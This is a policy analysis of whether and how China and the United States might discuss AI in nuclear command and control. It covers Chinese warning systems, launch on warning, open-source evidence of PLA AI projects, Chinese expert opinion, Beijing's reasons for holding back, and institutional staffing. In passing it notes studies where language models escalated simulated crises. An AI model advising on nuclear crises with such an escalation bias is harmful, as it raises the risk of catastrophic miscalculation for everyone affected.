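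China has also stopped talking when relations soured, but the evidence for this is mainly from July 2024, and China had already been avoiding a second meeting before it gave Taiwan as the reason. In autumn 2026, Xi met Trump at the Shenzhen summit even though the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips three days earlier, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Chinese delegates had previously complained about export controls in Geneva. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the détente.

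Chips may matter less to Beijing than Taiwan does, or Xi, as host of a summit with some twenty other economies, may have been unwilling to cancel the week's most important meeting over an export rule. Either way, a bad week in relations does not automatically end talks, especially those between the presidents. The channels run by officials look more fragile, and Washington has let one lapse too.

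In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to the relationship. China did not formally make the AI dialogue conditional on this, but it had suspended the nuclear talks over Taiwan two years earlier. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Judging by the last three years, they are more likely to issue another general statement about human control than to set a date for specialists to discuss missile warning.

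## What is known about AI in China's nuclear forces?

China's NC3 is much harder to study than that of the United States, because the United States publishes budgets, contracts and testimony about its system, while China publishes principles and few details. Nobody seems to have shown publicly that China already uses AI in its NC3. There is better evidence that the PLA is buying and testing AI for many other military tasks, and that China is building a missile-warning system in which AI would be useful.

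### How China commands its nuclear forces

Much of what outsiders know comes from a March 2024 report by Peter Wood, Alex Stone and Thomas Corbett for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre. Saalman summarises the report. The Rocket Force has both conventional and nuclear missions, and China is fitting it into a joint command structure with the other services. In a nuclear campaign, though, the Central Military Commission, which holds nuclear authority, would most likely bypass the joint command and send orders directly to the launch units so that they could launch quickly. The main command centre is in Beijing. Lower command posts are in underground bunkers, on road vehicles or in aircraft, which makes it harder to destroy them all at once.

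Warning data appears to take a different route. Wood and colleagues describe a growing network of satellites, over-the-horizon radars, and radars meant to find stealth aircraft and low-flying cruise missiles. Joint theatre command posts, which also run conventional operations, collect and analyse the data and pass it on. Software that the PLA bought to sort conventional radar tracks could therefore influence a nuclear warning, even if nobody had decided to put AI into a nuclear system. The same could happen in the American system.

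The commission has changed a good deal since that report. China removed Zhang Youxia, formerly a top general, from it in August 2026, seven months after announcing an investigation into him, according to CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026). ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reports that the commission had only one general left by 29 October. Orders may still follow the same route, but outsiders can't easily tell who would now help Xi, the commission's chairman, judge whether a warning was real.

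### Launch on warning

China traditionally planned to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate, which would give its leaders time to find out what had happened. The Pentagon thinks China is now acquiring the means for an "early warning counterstrike", which is similar to launch on warning.

*The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) reviews the Pentagon's December 2025 assessment. Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of its launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then probably confirm the attack and add detail. If this is accurate, Korda writes, the early-warning system would work much like the American and Russian ones.

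An American land-based missile might take about 30 minutes to reach a silo in western China, roughly as long as a Russian missile takes to reach the United States. An alert after four minutes would then leave 26 minutes to confirm the attack, reach the leader, decide, send the order and launch. The radars cannot detect the missile until it rises above their horizon, so confirmation may use up a good part of that time. A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast might leave 11 minutes in all.

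Under such a timetable, software that can merge sensor data or reject a false alarm in seconds becomes much more attractive, but a mistake also becomes more dangerous. A state that waits for the first explosion can confirm that an attack is real before it responds, and launch on warning removes that check. If China launched on a false warning, it would unintentionally break its declared policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Beijing therefore has a strong reason to care how reliable warning software is, whatever it thinks of talks with Washington.

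China's progress is less certain. The Pentagon says that China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel missiles, which can launch quickly. These are "very likely" meant for an early-warning counterstrike, according to the Heritage Foundation's summary of the Pentagon's findings. China also probably added two warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025, and in December 2024 it launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, as it would need to do in such a counterstrike. But Korda and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists have not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to confirm that the silos are loaded, though the Pentagon may have better sources. The Pentagon also reports that corruption left some silos with lids that malfunctioned, which would be a problem for a force that had to launch within minutes.

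Korda's account of these findings does not mention AI. Launch on warning leaves little time, so it is reasonable to infer that it will bring AI into Chinese warning systems. But a government that feared false alarms could instead decide to keep the software simple.

### What the open sources show about AI

Official Chinese documents show that China wants AI in military command and better nuclear warning, command and rapid response, but the texts cited by Su and Yuan (2023) and by Saalman do not connect the two aims. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, by Su and Yuan, reports that the national AI plan of 2017 named command and decision-making as a priority for defence. It traces the nuclear aim back to the defence white paper of 2015. Saalman notes that the 2017 plan's only nuclear reference is to security at nuclear power plants.

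Everything more specific comes from technical journals, the press, company material and procurement records. Saalman's February 2026 survey compiles much of this material and sorts it by what the AI does, because functions are easier to compare across countries than doctrines. The survey is useful, but its executive summary is worded more strongly than the chapter it draws on. In the summary, Saalman writes that China "has integrated" decision-making and situational awareness in radars, early-warning platforms and two bombers. In the chapter, Saalman writes only that the bombers "may have some level of AI inclusion". The one early-warning platform under that heading is software for detecting cyberattacks, not missiles.

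The table sorts the main functions by the kind of evidence for them and their connection to NC3. The last column is a judgment based on what Saalman reports.

| Function of the AI | Evidence | Connection to NC3 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the course of hypersonic missiles | Press report on research at the Air Force Early Warning Academy | Direct, if China uses it to track an incoming attack |
| Recognising targets and combining data from several radars | Chinese newspaper report on a state missile maker's work since 2015 | Possible, but the purpose of the radars is unclear |
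| Detecting cyberattacks | Military contract from 2020 | Possible, if it protects nuclear networks |
| Building decision-making models | Ground Force contract with the company 4Paradigm | None shown |
| Analysing satellite images | Contracts from 2020 and press reports | Indirect, through intelligence about enemy forces |
| Wargames and training | Company material and press reports | Indirect, through what officers learn to expect |
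| Guiding missiles and helping bomber crews | Mostly inference from what AI could do | None; these are weapons |
| Modelling materials and debris | Papers from China's nuclear weapons laboratory | None |
| Steering drones and underwater vehicles | Contracts and press reports | None shown |

Only the first row clearly describes a missile-warning task, and it rests on one newspaper's account of academic research. An air force early-warning academy would more likely be trying to predict the path of another country's missile, though Saalman lists the research under the manoeuvrability of China's own missiles.

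China's use of AI in satellites is better documented. A commercial satellite, Jilin-1, reportedly identified small objects with 95 per cent precision after China equipped it with AI, and another AI-equipped satellite tracked an American aircraft carrier. Both cases involve surveillance of ships and objects on the ground rather than launch detection. But in a crisis, information from these satellites could reach the people who decide whether to use nuclear weapons, much as a chatbot's error about a cargo reportedly reached American commanders in 2026.

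The PLA has also experimented with large language models. Researchers connected a military AI to two commercial Chinese models, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark, to teach it about unpredictable human opponents. The PLA uses another Chinese model, DeepSeek, for non-combat support. Saalman also cites studies from outside China in which language models tended to escalate simulated crises. One suggested cause is that their training text contains more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down. This tendency would matter a great deal if a model advised a nuclear commander, but none of the Chinese projects Saalman describes uses one that way.

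In 2019, Kania found "initial indicators" that the PLA was exploring AI for early warning and decision support in NC3. Seven years later, the public evidence is still mostly of that kind. In *China and AI-Military Integration*, a brief published in May 2026, Yuan writes that information on AI in China's nuclear forces is hard to find. Yuan also writes that nuclear command systems "increasingly rely" on expert systems and deep learning, but does not say which countries' systems, and the passage seems to describe a general trend.

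The gaps in the record do not show that China has kept AI out of its nuclear forces. Most of the contracts in Saalman's survey date from 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and come from tenders that the PLA chose to publish. The PLA would be unlikely to advertise for nuclear warning software in the same way. Because of China's secrecy, which is also one of its reasons for avoiding talks, outsiders cannot tell a system with no AI from one with a lot. Even a confirmed purchase would not answer the main questions, such as whether an officer can see the raw sensor data and whether anyone has tested the software on false alarms.

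### What Chinese experts hope for and fear

Chinese scholars and officers have written about AI and nuclear weapons for years, and their work is easier to find than information about China's actual systems. Su and Yuan collected and translated much of this work. One Chinese analysis they quote lists three uses for AI. It could analyse intelligence to identify a nuclear attack faster and predict where an enemy may deploy nuclear weapons. It could improve nuclear command and control. It could also give missile launchers more autonomy and strengthen the "autonomous strike capability" of nuclear weapons.

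The last item is poor evidence of a Chinese programme, though it sounds alarming beside Beijing's statements on human control. The analysis surveys possibilities, and Chinese authors often describe what they think the United States and Russia are doing. It does show that people in China discuss the idea openly.

Some Chinese authors expect AI to make nuclear war less likely. In a 2018 report for Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argued that nuclear powers that distrust each other struggle to judge each other's intentions, and that better reconnaissance would give leaders more credible information. According to Saalman, they also thought AI could help monitor nuclear facilities under a disarmament agreement. Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University made a similar case in 2022, adding that more reliable warning would reduce misjudgment.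 Lin's doubts about verification do not apply here, since AI might help inspectors check warheads even if nobody can check a limit on AI.

Yuan reports that Chinese analysts have little trust in AI in nuclear command and insist on human intervention. They worry about unexplained errors, rushed decisions and corrupted training data, much as Lin, Shanahan and other Western authors do. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University adds that a cyberattack on a satellite's ground station could unintentionally damage nuclear command. Jiang suggests that China and the United States explore a promise not to attack each other's AI systems within NC3. Such a promise would cover an AI agent breaking into a command network, a case the Lima statement leaves out.

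On the Chinese side, Lu Chuanying, who used to head a research centre on cyberspace governance, fears that leaders will doubt an AI system in an emergency because nobody can see how it reached its answer. Shanahan, on the American side, fears that officers will trust it too much. Both could be right, since people may differ in how far they trust the system.

Some of these similarities may come from reading the same sources. Saalman points out that Chinese academic work on AI and nuclear weapons draws heavily on Western writing, and Su and Yuan quote two PLA analysts who were following an article by the British scholar James Johnson. The Chinese writers are also mostly academics, and the officers who run China's warning systems may think differently. Still, shared worries would give specialists from the two countries something to talk about, even if both sides learned them from the same articles.

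### The worry about mobile launchers

China's most important fear is that AI could help an attacker find its mobile missile launchers much faster, which has little to do with software in a command post. An attacker can locate a silo years in advance because it never moves. A mobile launcher survives because it can drive away before analysts have found it in a satellite image and sent its position to a missile crew.

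Chen and Zhu wrote in 2018 that American work on tracking mobile launchers had made China and Russia more concerned about being able to retaliate. They argued that AI could make retaliation less credible without finding every launcher. If stealthy uncrewed weapons could then reach the launchers at low risk, leaders on both sides would feel more pressure to strike first. The weaker side might build more dangerous weapons to compensate, or rush unsafe AI into service. It might also attack the enemy's sensors or feed them false data. Chen and Zhu recognised that such defences could cause misjudgment, and that a state might end up choosing between attacking too early and losing the war.

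More recent Chinese work, which Yuan reviews, extends the argument to submarines and missile defence. In this scenario, the United States would use AI to find Chinese launchers on land and at sea, destroy most of them with long-range conventional or nuclear weapons, and intercept any remaining missiles with defences also improved by AI. This would not require any change to American NC3.

The work that Yuan and Saalman describe does not prove that the United States can track China's launchers continuously. Many Chinese experts seem fairly calm about the present, and Yuan finds general confidence that deterrence will hold because nuclear states harden their forces, hide them and build more than they need. But military planners prepare for what a rival may be able to do in ten or twenty years, and China's nuclear expansion is consistent with such caution.

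The fear may also be one reason for the move towards launch on warning. If Beijing becomes less sure that its mobile missiles would survive, it has more reason to be able to fire its silo-based missiles before they are hit, and therefore to want AI that speeds up warning. This is an inference, since China has not explained why it built the silos. If it is right, talks confined to AI in NC3 would not address a main reason for wanting AI there.

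American officials would have similar worries to raise. Yuan cites a 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs* reporting that China has placed sensors in the oceans and in space, with the eventual aim of tracking American submarines around the world. The Chinese analysis that Su and Yuan quote includes, among the benefits of AI, predicting where an enemy's nuclear weapons are. So each country is developing technology that the other could see as a threat to its second strike.

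China most fears American satellites, drones, conventional missiles and missile defences. It could accept every proposal on warning software without making its launchers any less exposed.

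## Why does Beijing hold back?

Chinese officials have repeatedly refused to negotiate over the size of China's arsenal or describe it in detail, but they do not seem to have publicly refused to discuss AI in nuclear command. Most forecasts that China will stay out of talks on AI extrapolate from its refusals to discuss its arsenal. Some of the reasons for those refusals also apply to AI, but others apply only to negotiating warhead numbers with the United States and don't explain why Chinese engineers couldn't discuss false alarms with the Americans.

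### The gap in numbers

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that China had 620 warheads in January 2026, according to Vision IAS's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) Yearbook 2026 Released* (2026). The United States and Russia had roughly 3,700 to 4,400 each, according to The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse*. China has about a sixth or a seventh as many as either. DW, also using SIPRI's figures, reports that the United States and Russia together hold about 83 per cent of the world's usable warheads.

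In its November 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office argued that the countries with the largest arsenals should first make "drastic and substantive reductions", and that the other nuclear states would join negotiations "when conditions are ripe". Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded more bluntly on 16 October 2026, after Trump said that the United States was consulting China and Russia about denuclearisation. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, Mao said that China's forces were nowhere near the same order of magnitude, and that asking China to join disarmament negotiations at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible.

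A day earlier, the Chinese embassy in Washington had told reporters that China was open to consultations with the United States on arms control, according to the Chinese service of the Russian news agency Sputnik. The two statements are compatible if consultations differ from negotiations to cut weapons, and Beijing has kept to that distinction. Five weeks later, Xi agreed in Shenzhen to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

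That summit produced two small signs that China's position may be shifting. Xi's published remarks did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China takes part in arms control. Trump also told Fox News that the Chinese had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. Even at the low end of SIPRI's range, such a cut would leave the United States with about 1,700 stockpiled warheads, nearly three times China's total. But the reported offer is Trump's paraphrase of a private conversation, and one omission from a speech is weak evidence of a new policy.

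The gap in warhead numbers explains very well why China avoids talks on limits, but not why it would avoid talks on warning software, since a false alarm is at least as dangerous to a country with 620 warheads as to one with 4,000. Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University, makes a similar distinction in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025). Wu accepts that limits are unrealistic while China is so far behind, but treats its reluctance to discuss launch notifications and similar measures as a separate puzzle.

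### Secrecy and no first use

Wu's explanation starts with the Cold War. Washington and Moscow each feared that the other might strike first out of fear of being struck, so hotlines and notifications made both safer. China, the weaker party, instead faced American nuclear threats during the Korean War and two crises over Taiwan, and a Soviet threat in 1969. Wu (2025) argues in *Keeping Pace with the Times*, the journal article behind the shorter essay, that this experience produced a tradition of strict secrecy that puts building up forces ahead of reassuring rivals.

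China officially justifies its secrecy by saying it is already transparent about what matters. In the white paper, it argues that openness about "intentions and policies" has the most practical value at present, and calls its no-first-use policy "the most practical measure of transparency". It also says each state should decide voluntarily what else to reveal. China thus tells other countries when it would use nuclear weapons, but not how many it has or where they are.

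Other governments can't verify China's intentions, though. China promises to keep its forces "at the minimum level required for national security" but gives no number, so the minimum can rise without a change in policy. By Wu's figures, the stockpile grew from about 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang 2026) cites the promise alongside American intelligence that a third of China's new silos now hold missiles. Peach reports that Chinese participants in the July 2025 dialogue told the Americans that China now saw its existing arsenal as too small for minimum deterrence.

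If secrecy is what holds Beijing back, we would expect it to accept declarations but refuse to share data, and that is more or less what it has done. China and the United States declared in 1998 that they would not target their nuclear weapons at each other, and all five recognised nuclear powers made a similar statement in 2000. Neither declaration required any disclosure, and neither did the Lima sentence on human control.

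China does make exceptions to its secrecy, however. It has signed an agreement with Russia under which they notify each other of ballistic missile launches, and it told several countries in advance about its Pacific test in September 2024. But it did not answer an American proposal for regular notification. China will therefore share some military data by agreement when it trusts the other party, or when it can choose the occasion, so its secrecy depends partly on politics.

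AI would make the problem worse in one respect, because an engineer who explained how Chinese software recognises a false alarm would also be telling an enemy how to disguise a real attack as one. The engineer could still discuss what "human control" means, or how to test software when little real data exists, without revealing much.

China also wants others to commit to no first use before it will discuss their proposals. It gave the other four powers a draft treaty on mutual no first use in 1994 and proposed the idea again in a working paper in July 2024. In the white paper, it says that no risk-reduction measures suit all nuclear states, and that these states should begin by abandoning deterrence based on first use. It also condemns as "hypocritical" those who create crises while calling for lower nuclear risks.

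Xi agreed to the Lima statement and the Shenzhen dialogue even though the United States has not adopted no first use, so its adoption cannot be a strict precondition for talks. Beijing seems to treat it as a condition for being more open about China's forces, and as a ready counter-proposal when Americans ask for information.

### Missile defence

Missile defence is close to the central issue for a small nuclear force, though American officials may see Chinese complaints about it as another attempt to change the subject. Suppose that a first strike destroys 90 per cent of a country's warheads and the attacker can intercept 50 of the rest. A country with 4,000 warheads would have 400 left, of which 350 would get through. China would have 62 left, of which 12 would get through. The strike and interception figures are invented, but they show why the same defence worries China far more than Russia.

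The United States is planning such a system, Golden Dome, with interceptors in space. Sun (2025), in *Statement at the General Debate*, told the United Nations that the project was "seriously undermining strategic mutual trust and strategic stability". Sun Xiaobo led China's side in the 2023 nuclear consultation, so the complaint comes from the office that would have to approve any further talks. At the July 2025 dialogue, American participants replied that Golden Dome would be expensive and slow, and was unlikely to work before Trump left office, but they conceded that it could be destabilising.

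Wu thinks Chinese strategists are unlikely to accept that they share an interest with the United States in avoiding nuclear risks until they believe China's forces could survive a first strike. Wu therefore wants Washington to restrain its own forces and accept that each country is vulnerable to the other. Wu also wants Beijing to learn to see arms control as more than a way of holding China down. An American critic could object that Wu asks the United States to move first while China's arsenal is growing quickly, and that China's silos are one reason Americans now discuss deploying more warheads.

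Events since 2025 support a weaker version of Wu's claim. Trump announced Golden Dome in January 2025 and has not given it up, yet Xi agreed to an AI dialogue and a nuclear-risk dialogue the following year. China's fear for its second-strike capability has not kept it away from meetings, though that fear may well explain why it has offered so little at them.

### Taiwan and export controls

China links the talks to Taiwan, although warning software has little to do with American arms sales to the island. It gave those sales as its reason for suspending consultations in July 2024. The embassy's offer in October 2026 similarly required the United States to respect China's key interests and create the conditions for resuming consultations. In Shenzhen, Xi asked the other two presidents to respect one another's core interests and not challenge "red lines", according to *China, Russia, US hold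 groundbreaking summit in South China’s Shenzhen* (Zhao and Sun, 2026). Chinese officials regularly use "core interests" to refer to Taiwan.

There is less evidence that export controls explain Beijing's reluctance. The white paper opposes the "abuse" of such controls and complains of countries that cut supply chains in the name of non-proliferation, but it does not make talks depend on export controls. In *Can China and the US Find Common Ground*, published in The Diplomat in July 2024, two outside researchers, Mathew Yeo and Hyeyoon Jeong, suggested that American restrictions on AI chips might have led Beijing to hold out for concessions. This was their inference, and they did not cite a Chinese official for it.

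Under a strict policy of linkage, Beijing would not have agreed to the Lima statement so soon after the suspension, or to the Shenzhen summit so soon after the new chip rules. The Arms Control Association reports that Chinese and American officials also met quietly during 2026, on the sidelines of multilateral gatherings, to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing. They did so without reviving the formal consultation, even though the subject is more sensitive than the definition of a human in the loop.

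So linkage seems to apply mainly to formal, publicly announced arms control talks between the two countries. Beijing loses little by suspending those to make a point about Taiwan. An exchange on AI testing might continue if neither government publicly described it as arms control. It could still be suspended in a serious crisis over Taiwan, when both sides would need it most.

### From AI to warheads

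Analysts often suspect Beijing fears that talks about software would lead to a demand to count missiles. China would have some grounds for this fear, but no official Chinese statement cited here gives it as a reason, so the motive remains an inference.

In April 2019 the Chinese vice premier Liu He visited the White House for trade negotiations, and Trump raised three-way arms control with China and Russia. Trump's officials then publicly pressed China to join, and for a time they made the extension of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, depend on it. An earlier Chinese article on US-Soviet arms control recounts the episode and concludes that China will probably find it hard to avoid some form of participation as its forces grow. The AI exchange also began alongside trade talks, in September 2026, and the White House said afterwards that Trump had advocated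 three-way arms control negotiations during Xi's visit.

Western supporters of AI talks sometimes describe it as an advantage that the talks could lead to broader nuclear negotiations. Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, launched a project in November 2026 to explore how nuclear risk reduction might "piggyback" on the momentum behind managing AI. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026), published just before the May summit, proposed that each side share its assessment of the other's AI systems and let the other correct it. The exchange was meant to avoid stockpile numbers while serving as a first step towards a strategic stability dialogue. A cautious Chinese official could read either proposal as confirmation that AI talks are a way to draw China into broader nuclear negotiations.

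If the fear matters, China should be more willing to discuss AI or nuclear risk when the other is off the agenda. The September agreement on AI does not mention nuclear weapons, and reports of the Shenzhen declaration do not mention AI. This fits, but the Americans accepted both texts and may have had their own reasons for keeping the subjects apart. Lima is a partial counterexample because China addressed both subjects there, though only in a single sentence that did not set up any meetings.

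### Rules drafted elsewhere

The history of nuclear test bans helps explain Chinese suspicion of rules that others propose. In 1963, a year before China's first test, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States tried to bring China into a treaty restricting tests. When China signed the comprehensive ban in 1996, it had conducted 45 tests, while the United States had conducted 1,050. Wu writes that the ban locked China's programme at a low technical level. Many Chinese concluded that the superpowers restrict a technology once they have finished testing it.

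Yeo and Jeong cite congressional testimony that the United States has abundant military data for training AI, while China has few military applications. If Chinese planners share that view, they may not want to accept an early limit on AI in nuclear command, control and communications before they know which options they need. This is an inference, but Perry World House lists the desire for flexibility early in a technology's adoption as a general obstacle to agreement.

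Beijing's stated objection is about who writes the rules. Sun said the United Nations should be "the main platform" for discussing military AI and warned against "discriminatory and exclusive standards". China also reacts badly to public pressure. In August 2026 the United States and other countries complained at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that recent missile tests in the Pacific had not followed "standard practices" for advance notice. Their statement did not name China, which had tested a submarine-launched missile in July. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the statement politically motivated, according to Xinhua's *China urges relevant countries to stop abusing multilateral arms control mechanisms* (2026).

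Wu expected this, having argued a year earlier that criticising China in international forums would reinforce its view of arms control as a political weapon. Dean publicly asked China for a promise on AI in May 2024 and got no public answer, but the presidents' private conversation in Lima produced one. China's suspicion of Western rules therefore predicts fairly well which documents it will sign, but has not kept it out of bilateral talks on AI, even though these bypass the UN.

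### A pledge Washington had already made

Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023 but did not agree on AI in nuclear command. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* suggested that the United States had been in a weak bargaining position. It had already promised in its 2022 nuclear policy to keep a human in the loop, so it was asking China for a commitment while giving up nothing new. The article also pointed to "reactive devaluation", people's tendency to value an offer less because an adversary made it.

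Yeo and Jeong repeated the argument in The Diplomat eight months later, when they thought Washington might seem to be coaxing China into a promise that required the Americans to give up nothing. The argument is plausible, but both articles infer Beijing's motive from outside. It also explains at most why China delayed, since China later accepted a narrower version of the pledge in Lima, with no public sign that Biden offered anything new in return.

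China was not the only state that hesitated. The Lawfare article also reported that in February 2023 the United States included a line on human control of nuclear weapons in a draft declaration on military AI, but removed it by November because consultations with other governments had shown that it might deter them from signing.

The table sets both articles' forecasts, and the one Chatham House made in May 2026, against what happened next:

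| Forecast | Prediction | What happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfare, after the November 2023 summit | A shared view on keeping autonomy out of nuclear command "may take a while" | China agreed about a year later on the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not on the rest of the command system |
| The Diplomat, July 2024 | A formal pact on humans in the loop was "highly implausible" | A non-binding statement followed in four months; there is still no formal pact |
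| Chatham House, May 2026 | Agreement on nuclear limits was "highly unlikely", but progress on AI risks was possible | No limits; an AI dialogue and an incident channel, both announced in September |

The two earlier forecasts were too pessimistic about a promise from China but are still right about anything stronger. Yeo and Jeong's proposed remedy has held up better than their prediction. They suggested breaking the "loop" into steps and seeking agreement on human involvement in some of them. In one of their examples, China would accept it only for the final decision, which is roughly what Xi did. In that example the United States would have promised full human control of nuclear targeting in return, but China seems to have agreed without such a promise.

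The forecasts in these articles are therefore partly outdated as evidence that China will not talk about AI and nuclear weapons. Chatham House's forecast has held up better because it separated talks about risk from talks about numbers of weapons.

### What the reasons block

Beijing's reasons for holding back vary in which kinds of participation they obstruct. The table shows how each reason affects four kinds. The entries are judgments based on China's statements and conduct up to early December 2026.

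| Reason | A general pledge | Talks on terms and procedures | Describing real systems | Limits or inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller arsenal | Does not block | Does not block | Discourages | Blocks |
| Secrecy | Does not block | Discourages | Blocks | Blocks |
| No first use should come first | Does not block | Discourages | Blocks, on China's stated terms | Discourages |
| Missile defence | Does not block | Discourages | Discourages | Blocks |
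| Taiwan | Does not block | Has blocked formal talks | Discourages | Discourages |
| Export controls | Does not block | No clear effect | Discourages | Discourages |
| Fear of a slide to numbers | Does not block | Discourages, if nuclear officials lead | Discourages | Blocks |
| Suspicion of Western rules | Blocks texts that others drafted | Affects the choice of forum | Discourages | Blocks outside the UN |
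| Pledge already made | May have delayed it | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Taiwan is the only reason China has given for closing a channel. The second column matters most for technical-level talks, and its most common entry is a discouragement that a president could override. The firmest obstacles in the last two columns come mainly from the size and vulnerability of China's forces, which a summit cannot change quickly.

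### Why Beijing might want to join

China also has reasons to take part, and status may be the most persuasive. It is one of the two leading powers in AI, whereas in talks about warheads it has a sixth of the American stockpile and is asked to explain why it wants more. Perry World House wants proposals that suit China's standing in AI, and thinks agreement may be easier where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than elsewhere in either field.

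Talks also appeal to China because it fears restrictions written by others and could help draft the rules. Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, interprets the white paper as showing that the government now presents itself as a "rule-shaper" and accepts risk reduction selectively, on its own terms. Sun also told the UN that China's willingness to discuss strategic risk reduction "will not change", but that assurance does not commit China to a date.

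An accident is another danger. Jiang, the Fudan University scholar who proposed that neither country attack the AI in the other's NC3, warns that AI could overwhelm traditional defences and speed up a crisis. Jiang wants both presidents to reaffirm human control, and suggests a ban on putting nuclear weapons on unmanned platforms, fail-safe mechanisms, and joint training for other nuclear-armed states. The training idea stands out because Chinese and American specialists would first have to agree on what good practice is.

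China can get much of what it wants from talks without participating fully. Summits already give Xi equal standing with the American president, and China can seek influence over rules at the UN, where it has more allies. It can also make its own warning software safer without telling anyone. But it cannot reduce the chance that American software will misread a Chinese launch on its own, nor can it learn alone what American officers would do about an ambiguous alert. Those are good reasons for specialists to meet, and they grow stronger as both countries prepare to react faster.

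The record so far suggests that these interests are enough to bring China to a pledge or a general dialogue, but not enough to make it describe its systems. Beijing may also care less about the subject than the people who study it do. Jiang urges Chinese and American experts to persuade both governments to make AI and nuclear weapons a priority in their relations, which suggests that neither government has done so yet.

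## Who would have to be in the room, and what stands in the way in each government?

A useful meeting on AI in nuclear command would need people who know how the warning and command systems work and people with permission to discuss them. In both countries these are mostly different people, since diplomats are allowed to discuss the systems but the officers who run them cannot speak freely.

The table lists the main institutions. The last column is partly a judgment.

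| Institution | What it could bring | What limits it in talks |
|---|---|---|
| **China** | | |
| Central Military Commission | Authority over nuclear forces | Rarely meets Americans; one general left beside Xi |
| Rocket Force | Experience of running land-based missiles | Needs approval from above to speak |
| Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control | Responsibility for both AI and nuclear weapons | Cannot direct the PLA |
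| Nuclear weapons laboratory | Scientists who know warheads and computing | Secrecy |
| Military academies | Officers and scholars who already speak abroad | Cannot commit anyone; may not know current systems |
| **United States** | | |
| White House | Power to set policy for every agency | Staff and priorities change with the president |
| Strategic Command | Experience of running nuclear forces | Secrecy, and a law on contacts with the PLA |
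| Pentagon policy office | Regular talks with the PLA | Does not run the systems |
| State Department's arms control bureau | Responsibility for escalation risks and new technology | Has not led on AI with China |
| Energy Department laboratories | Nuclear scientists who also test AI models | Secrecy and counterintelligence rules |
| Treasury | Access to Trump; the lead on AI with China in 2026 | Small staff, no nuclear role |

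China assigns responsibility for AI diplomacy more clearly than the United States does. The Foreign Ministry's arms control department is formally responsible for AI as well as for missiles and nuclear weapons, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). In Washington, several agencies share responsibility for AI. But the Chinese department does not control the systems it would be discussing. Asia Society writes that the Foreign Ministry lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the PLA or the agencies that manage AI.

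China's Defence Ministry has no command authority over the armed forces, and its minister, Dong Jun, does not sit on the Central Military Commission, as Martina, Hunnicutt and Chu (2026) point out in *Fall of top Chinese general stirs US uncertainty about China's military*. An American defense secretary who meets Dong is therefore talking to someone outside the nuclear chain of command.

The American representative in 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, was an odder choice. He led on AI because the dialogue grew out of trade negotiations, which he also ran. His counterpart before the September summit was He Lifeng, the vice premier in charge of trade talks, according to CBS News' *Bessent meets with Chinese counterpart ahead of Trump-Xi summit*. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that after the May summit, Bessent described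 the aim as keeping powerful AI models away from non-state actors. Missile warning has little to do with that aim or with either official's usual work.

### Expertise and authority

In June 2026 Asia Society examined how both governments would staff the AI dialogue and found an "expertise-authority gap". The people who know most about testing advanced AI have little power, while the agencies with authority mostly lack the ability to test it. Asia Society doesn't deny that mistrust matters, but it argues that neither government has an institution that could carry out cooperation even when presidents want it.

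The best American example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests models from the leading companies. It has more of this expertise than any other part of the government, but its agreements with companies are voluntary and it can't block a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the center's new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. China's nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes and does no testing itself, though some of its members do.

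The Energy Department is closer to the nuclear problem. Since April 2024 its nuclear security agency and laboratories have run classified tests of whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Their scientists understand both AI and nuclear secrecy. But the tests concern the spread of weapons and provide little evidence about whether software can recognise a false missile alarm.

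Asia Society expects that it will take at least one or two years to set up a loose set of channels, starting with risks such as cyberattacks and biological misuse. Its study covers commercial AI, so its diagnosis needs adjusting for nuclear command. In nuclear command, the people with authority and the people with operational knowledge work in the same or closely linked organizations, namely Strategic Command in the United States and the Central Military Commission and its forces in China. But neither government normally sends those people to talk to the other.

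In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), Brookings commentators Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander want each delegation to combine senior officials with real experts, to avoid another mismatch like the one in Geneva. They describe the American team in Geneva as technical experts, while Asia Society calls it generalist. The two descriptions could both be accurate, since someone can be an expert on technology policy without having tested a model or worked a missile-warning shift.

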